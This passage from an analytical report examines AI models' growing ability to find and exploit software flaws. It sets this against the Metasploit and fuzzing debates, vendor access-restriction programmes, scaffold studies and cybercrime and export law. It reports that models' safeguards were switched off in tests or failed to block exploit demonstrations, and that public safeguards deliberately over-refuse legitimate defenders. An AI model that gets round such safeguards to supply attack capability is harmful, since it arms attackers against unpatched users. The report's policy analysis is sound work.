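Longer attacks benefit more from a high token limit. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models from August 2024 to February 2026 on two simulated networks. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and doing so required no particular technical skill from the person running the model.

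Performance rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each tenfold increase in tokens brought a similar improvement. Further progress therefore becomes much more expensive, as it does when someone adds machines to a fuzzing run. Spending more on tokens also doesn't fully replace directing the model well, since people in Yu and colleagues' study who used similar numbers of tokens got very different results.

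On this evidence, novices have gained most on short, well-defined tasks, where a few dollars can now buy results that used to require an expert. Experience and money both still seem to help in longer attacks, but no study has measured which helps more.

### From one flaw to a whole attack

Two accounts describe untrained people succeeding with a model, but they are weaker evidence than the experiments. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026), a CyberScoop reporter with no coding experience, describes using two free models to find and report a flaw in a WordPress plugin with more than 40,000 active installations. The work took six hours. A third party confirmed the flaw within 24 hours, and it received a CVE.

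This was one person's attempt, with no comparison to someone working without a model. A model had also steered Otto towards plugins, where more than 90% of WordPress vulnerabilities are found. CyberScoop might not have reported the attempt if it had failed. The flaw also does not let an attacker break in directly, because the attacker would have to trick a logged-in administrator's browser into making a change.

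In the other account, Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a remote code execution flaw overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning. The company doesn't say how many engineers tried this or how often it failed. Even without security training, Anthropic's engineers also know far more about software than most people.

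Neither account involves attacking an organisation, which requires choosing a target, getting in, and moving from one machine to the next. In Yu and colleagues' study, all 40 people gained some access to the outer machines, but only 16 got a result on the internal network.

The newest models can get much further without help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models completed an attack on Zero Energy, a simulated network, in every run that finished. The network has stronger security than the institute's earlier company network, and its designers did not plant a way in. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

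AISI ran these tests with the models' cybersecurity safeguards switched off. A beginner using the public versions would have to get past those safeguards, and nobody seems to have published a trial of how far beginners get with models this strong.

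## What the comparison implies for dual-use risk and its control

Security specialists argued about whether to publish exploits long before language models could write them. Metasploit was at the centre of that argument, and much of it applies to language models too.

### The argument over Metasploit

Moore created Metasploit when, in his view, criminals had exploits and most defenders did not. In Route Fifty's *How zero-day exploits can improve security* (2012), he calls the project partly political and says he wanted to put both sides "on the same footing". A public module lets a server's owner test whether a known attack works on it. Public exploits also put pressure on software companies. According to TechTarget's *Metasploit Review*, these companies in the early 2000s often denied that reported flaws existed or tried to silence the people who found them, and a working exploit made denial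 much harder. The campaign group Privacy International similarly defends hacking tools in general as a check on companies' claims about their own security.

Pete Lindstrom, an analyst at Spire Security, agreed that an organisation could use Metasploit to reduce its own risk. But he thought the tool significantly increased overall risk, because attackers can strike long before most organisations have patched.

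Moore replied that nearly all recent modules for browsers and similar software copied attacks that criminals were already using. That answers the charge that Metasploit invents new attacks, but not Lindstrom's objection, because an attack that one group knows does more damage once thousands of people have it. Moore also said in 2012 that "the bad guys don't use Metasploit", but the later counts of criminal servers contradict this.

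A case from August 2012 supports both sides of the debate over publishing exploits. Attackers were already exploiting a Java flaw when Metasploit's developers released a module for it, and Oracle, which maintains Java, had no patch yet. Anyone could then use the module to attack computers whose owners couldn't yet fix the flaw. When Oracle released a patch, the developers used the module to confirm that the patch worked.

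Two people in the debate over publishing exploits changed their minds, in opposite directions. David Litchfield, a vulnerability researcher, had compared a penetration tester without tools to a mechanic without tools. In 2003 the SQL Slammer worm infected 75,000 systems, although a patch was available, using an attack based largely on a proof of concept he had published. He still favoured research, but concluded that researchers had to consider the consequences of publishing. Marcus Ranum of Tenable Network Security had believed that Metasploit simply increased risk. He came to see a "co-evolutionary process", in which easier attacks force owners to strengthen their systems, and he doubted that anyone knew enough to say whether the added risk or the hardening was greater. Statistics on published exploits suggest that publication does lead to more attacks, but they can't measure how much hardening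 it also causes.

Richard Bejtlich, a former chief security officer at the incident response company Mandiant, later made a more detailed case against publication in *Security community tools help intruders*. He argued that public tools save attackers from having to develop their own, give everyone else the abilities of a few top groups, and make attackers harder to identify because so many use the same software. He saw little prospect of stopping publication, and asked researchers to release each new tool with a way to detect it.

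His proposal works for a Metasploit module because the module's author knows what the exploit will send. An AI company can't supply signatures for exploits that its model hasn't written yet. It can describe patterns in the output of particular agents, such as the text that ARTEX leaves in its commands, but attackers can change those.

Joshua Corman, a security executive, summed up Metasploit's effect as "HD Moore's Law", which holds that the power of casual attackers grows at the rate of Metasploit. Metasploit has grown by about four modules a week. If casual attackers can use models that write exploits, their power will depend instead on the best model they can get and afford.

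Publishing research may also help attackers by adding to what models learn. Patrick Fussell, who leads IBM's attack simulation team, writes in *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data* that a technique described on a public website can end up in a model's training data. Less experienced attackers used to need time to set up a laboratory and learn the technique, which gave defenders time to respond. Fussell expects specialists to share their newest work in private groups instead of publishing it. That would slow some attackers, but beginners and smaller security teams would lose a source they have relied on.

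### What fuzzing suggests about the long run

Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic are optimistic about language models because of what happened with fuzzing. People worried that large-scale fuzzing would help attackers find flaws faster, and the researchers say it did. But fuzzers then became a standard defensive tool, and OSS-Fuzz now uses them to protect important open-source projects. The researchers expect language models to follow the same course "eventually", after a difficult transition.

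Böhme and Falk found that each further flaw takes more effort to find, which gives some support to this expectation because whoever searches first has an advantage. A repair also protects everyone who installs it, so a defender's search can benefit millions of people.

But the argument assumes that both sides keep using the same tool. Language models have been improving every few months, and a better model can find flaws that an earlier one missed. After Mozilla's large clean-up of Firefox in April 2026, for example, a newer model found dozens more high-severity flaws. Defenders keep their advantage only if they can use each new model before attackers do.

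Fuzzing also became useful to defenders partly because Google paid for OSS-Fuzz's machines and the staff to run them, which many open-source projects couldn't have afforded. AI companies are offering similar help. OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised access to its defensive programme over six months. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits in April, along with $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. These credits pay for searching for bugs and writing patches, but volunteer maintainers still need time to review the results.

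### Where the precedents stop fitting

Neither Metasploit nor a fuzzer raises quite the same problem as a language model:

| | Metasploit module | Fuzzer | Language model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can give an attacker | A finished attack on one known flaw | An input that causes a failure | An attack on a known or unknown flaw |
| What it can give a defender | A test of a machine or a patch | An input that reproduces the fault | Both of these, and a proposed patch |
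| What defenders can look for | The known exploit and payload | Usually nothing, because fuzzing happens on the searcher's own machines | Behaviour that may vary from run to run |
| Who can cut off a user | Nobody, once the user has a copy | Nobody, once the user has a copy | The company that runs the model, but nobody if the user has a copy |

The first row is the main reason to doubt the fuzzing precedent. An attacker who found a crash by fuzzing still needed scarce skill to build an exploit. A maintainer could often fix the fault without building one, so the same crash was usually worth more to the maintainer. OpenAI's Linux search in October produced exploits for $1,280 each, which removes much of the maintainer's advantage.

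Language models can write patches, which gives defenders an advantage that Metasploit and fuzzers don't offer. But a good patch can be hard to write. CSET warns against "patching the exploit", which means blocking one way of reaching a flaw without fixing its cause. A patch to code that runs many times a second also mustn't slow the program down much. A model that tests its patch only by checking that its own exploit now fails may therefore accept a patch with either problem.

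The difference in the last row favours defenders. Metasploit's developers can't tell who is using a copy of their software, let alone stop them, whereas a company that runs its own model can check users' identities, watch for misuse and close accounts. Developers lose that control when anyone can download the model, as with some of the DeepSeek models that attackers already use.

### The gap between a patch and its installation

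Releasing a patch for a software flaw also creates an n-day, because attackers can learn from the patch where the flaw was, but the patch protects only the machines that have installed it. This was true before language models, but attackers had less time to attack unpatched machines because writing an exploit took longer.

Suppose 1,000 servers have a flaw, and every ten days their owners patch half of the servers that are still vulnerable. If an exploit takes ten days to write, 500 servers are still vulnerable when it is ready. If a language model writes it in one day, about 933 are. To get that number down to 500, the owners would have to patch ten times as fast.

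One day isn't an extreme assumption. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a disclosed flaw in the Windows kernel. That is a single case, and other flaws take longer.

Defenders can also use models to repair flaws faster. CyberScoop reports that customers used Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans code and suggests patches, to fix more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. But CyberScoop also cites a joint report in which three security organisations, the Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP, say defenders are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term.

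By June, the partners in Anthropic's restricted programme had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the bottleneck is now verifying, disclosing and patching flaws. The company plans to shift its support towards those tasks.

Junfeng Yang, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Lake that AI has made old flaws cheaper to find and exploit without speeding up defence as much. He thinks this imbalance could be temporary, because an AI system running alongside a website might one day install urgent patches without interrupting the site. Carlini and colleagues recommend simpler measures for now, such as automatic updates, shorter patching deadlines and more releases outside the normal schedule. These should help most with browsers and phones, which can usually update themselves. They do little for a product whose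 supplier no longer exists, or for a machine that its owner can't safely restart.

Fixing a flaw before the software is released is safest, because no user then has the flawed version. The flaw Big Sleep found in SQLite in 2024 was fixed this way. The argument that defenders will have the advantage in the long run is strongest for unreleased code, since a developer can run a model on every change while an attacker has to wait for the release. It is much weaker for old code already installed on millions of machines.

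### Control by access

One way to give defenders time to patch is to give them the strongest models first. Anthropic did this in April 2026 through Project Glasswing, giving Mythos Preview to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations. Cheng and colleagues report that a main reason for restricting access was the model's skill at building exploits, more than its skill at finding flaws. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare.

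A week later, Anthropic released the same underlying model in two versions: Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was for the general public, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners. If Fable's safeguards flag a cybersecurity request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set the safeguards to block many harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. Some of those harmless requests come from legitimate defenders, whose questions often look like an attacker's.

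In October Anthropic expanded its programme for vetted security professionals from a single level of access to three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis and checking flaws | Authorised penetration tests and exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
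| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None; the US government takes part in the review |

Applicants for Red Team Access must show evidence of real security work, such as a recent CVE credit or testers with recognised certificates. Anthropic bans extortion, mass destruction of data and denial-of-service attacks at every tier. Approved users generally have to let Anthropic retain their data so it can look for misuse, which may be awkward for a testing firm that holds its clients' secrets.

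OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two tiers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) says that Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders its general models with fewer restrictions, while Daybreak Red adds models trained for security research. OpenAI measured how often its models completed advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% through Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the specialised version, completed 95.0%.

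The two models differ much less in skill. On ExploitGym, GPT-5.6-Cyber scored 32.1%, according to The Hacker News, compared with a reported 30.3% for the public model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The restriction on the Cyber model therefore seems to control mainly what the model will agree to do. Most of the ability is already in the public model, so keeping that ability from attackers depends on the public model's safeguards.

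In November, OpenAI limited the next version, GPT-6 Cyber, to selected Daybreak Red customers. The model scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, and OpenAI rates its cybersecurity abilities as "Critical".

These programmes give AI companies a lot of power over the security industry. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. The companies choose who gets the best tools and also earn money from them. Defenders without approval get more refusals, a common complaint according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Restricted access also makes the companies' claims harder to check, because outside researchers may need a company's permission to test its model.

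Anthropic has tried to reach more defenders by selling the model's results instead of access to the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products that run Mythos 5 in the background and return only a patch or a security alert. The company also announced $35 million in credits for open-source security. Customers of these products can't ask the model for an exploit. But a suggested patch shows where the flaw is, so the arrangement is safest when the customer owns the code and nobody else has a copy.

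### Would smaller models do as well?

Restricting one model achieves little if attackers can get similar results from another. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) argue in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* that the ability to attack comes from the whole system, including the scaffold and how people test it, so controlling models is necessary but not sufficient.

Their own experiment used a model with 1.2 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. That is small enough to run on a laptop. The target was a C program of about 550 lines with nine planted flaws:

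| Set-up | Flaws found, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Model with the complete scaffold | 9 |
| Model without the hand-built parts, counting correctly cited lines | 2 |
| Model without the hand-built parts, counting only crashes | 0 |

The tiny model contributed almost nothing to this result. The perfect score came almost entirely from searches for suspicious code patterns, hand-made inputs and a memory-error sanitizer, and another part of the system had also found the one flaw credited to the model. The researchers had improved the scaffold over five versions against these same nine flaws, and they say the score shouldn't be read as an estimate of what the model can do. The experiment is good evidence that a combined score can give a model too much credit, but poor evidence that a good scaffold can make a tiny model dangerous or that small models can replace large ones.

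Riegler and colleagues also cite a stronger case, AgentFlow, a system that automatically searches for better scaffolds. With an openly available model, it found ten previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser, including two critical sandbox escapes, and the browser's developer confirmed all ten. The search used 192 GPUs for seven days, or about 32,000 GPU-hours. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, it would cost about $65,000, which is too much for a casual attacker but not for an intelligence service or a successful ransomware group.

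Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tests the objection on two patched flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Semgrep, which makes code-scanning software, gave five other models eight attempts at each flaw. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and two that Semgrep classes as open-source. When the models had to read the whole file, none of the 80 attempts produced a complete and correct explanation. A model named the right function as its main finding and explained part of the problem in only three attempts.

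The models did much better when Semgrep showed them only the faulty function. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 then explained at least part of each flaw in all eight attempts. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed the OpenBSD flaw every time but always identified the other flaw, which was in the FreeBSD operating system. Semgrep considers the function an extremely revealing hint because finding the faulty code is most of the work.

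That criticism is fair when someone shows a model the answer and calls it a discovery, but an attacker doesn't need the hint if a scaffold can show the model every function in turn. The attacker would then have to deal with false alarms from sound functions, which Semgrep didn't measure. Eight attempts are also very few, since a model that succeeds 31% of the time would still fail all eight about 5% of the time. Anthropic's OpenBSD search took a thousand runs. Semgrep's results therefore show that these models were much less dependable than the Mythos announcement might suggest, but they don't show that a long search with them would fail.

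Both studies are mostly about finding flaws, but Anthropic was more worried about exploits. The Firefox test showed a much wider gap between models in that area, so restricting Mythos Preview probably kept an unusual ability from most attackers in April 2026.

The lead was already narrowing that month. On 30 April, 23 days after the Mythos announcement, the UK's AI Security Institute published results for GPT-5.5 that were close to those of Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 scored about three percentage points higher on expert-level tasks but completed the company network attack in one fewer of ten attempts. These results suggest that one company's restrictions delay wider access to such capabilities only for a limited time, though they don't prove that the two models are equally skilled at writing browser exploits. In June, Anthropic expected many other developers to have comparable models within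 six to 12 months.

Riegler and colleagues accept that restrictions delay attackers. They also consider the objection that withholding the model would stop most attackers, because they can't build a good scaffold. They reply that policy is aimed mainly at states and organised criminals, who have the expertise, and that anyone can get a scaffold once it is published. Attackers adopted ARTEX within weeks, which supports the second point. The first is less convincing, since the smaller and newer ransomware groups trying out agents may be the ones that restrictions would hold back.

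### What the law covers

Laws on hacking tools are older than language models, and most depend on what a tool is for. Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, an international treaty on cybercrime, requires countries to criminalise making or distributing programs "designed or adapted primarily" for committing computer crimes. The article exempts authorised testing. *Why Offensive Security Needs Engineering* notes that Germany and the UK have since passed laws against hacking tools, but mentions no known prosecution of a security researcher.

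Germany's 2007 law worried security researchers because almost any testing tool can also be used in a crime. In 2009 the country's constitutional court explained that the law covers a program only if its maker intended it for crime. British law also covers supplying a tool while believing that somebody is likely to use it for an offence. Moore argued that countries with strict rules had become less aware of security and less innovative, though TechTarget quotes no data for this.

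A general-purpose language model is even harder to fit into such laws than Metasploit because most of its uses have nothing to do with security. The laws can still apply to someone who uses a model to write malicious software or who builds and sells an agent for criminals.

Export controls instead restrict what crosses a border. The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among 42 countries, not including China, on exports of weapons and dual-use technology. In 2013 its members added controls related to "intrusion software", which is roughly software that evades detection or defeats a computer's protections to take data or run outside commands. The controls cover the technology for developing intrusion software and products specially designed to create, deliver or control it, but not the intrusion software itself.

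Researchers objected that the Wassenaar Arrangement's export controls might require them to get a licence just to report a flaw to a company abroad. In December 2017 its members exempted technology shared for vulnerability disclosure or for responding to cyber incidents. The controls also exclude software in the public domain, such as the free version of Metasploit, but some commercial attack tools may need a licence.

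It is less clear whether these controls cover language models. A general model isn't "specially designed" to create intrusion software, but a version trained to develop exploits, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber, comes closer to that description. The 2017 exemptions would not settle this, because they cover the exchange of technical knowledge, not products.

In June 2026 the US government applied export controls directly to two models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On 12 June, three days after their release, it ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from using them. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone, including the American defenders whom the restricted version was meant to help. Some US organisations got Mythos 5 back on 26 June, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

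The order followed a report by Amazon researchers that Fable 5 had identified several software flaws despite its safeguards and demonstrated how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested other models and found that many less capable ones could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but it was right to ask how much Fable 5 added to what anyone could already do. Riegler and colleagues point out that the government and the company had no shared way to measure this.

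An executive order of 2 June on advanced AI and security set up a clearinghouse through which government agencies share information about vulnerabilities. Anthropic has promised the government earlier access to its strongest models for testing, but says the wider industry standard it hopes for would be voluntary.

Under binding European Union rules, the EU's AI Office has been able since August 2026 to demand information about the most capable general-purpose models, evaluate them and, if necessary, restrict their availability. These powers apply more easily to a model's developer than to someone who builds a scaffold around it. Under guidance from 2025, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the change uses more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original, and building a scaffold involves no training.

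Riegler and colleagues propose that scaffold builders have a duty to assess what their systems can do. They intend it for companies and evaluators whose figures influence decisions about buying or restricting AI. They acknowledge that criminals would ignore it, so they would also keep restrictions on models.
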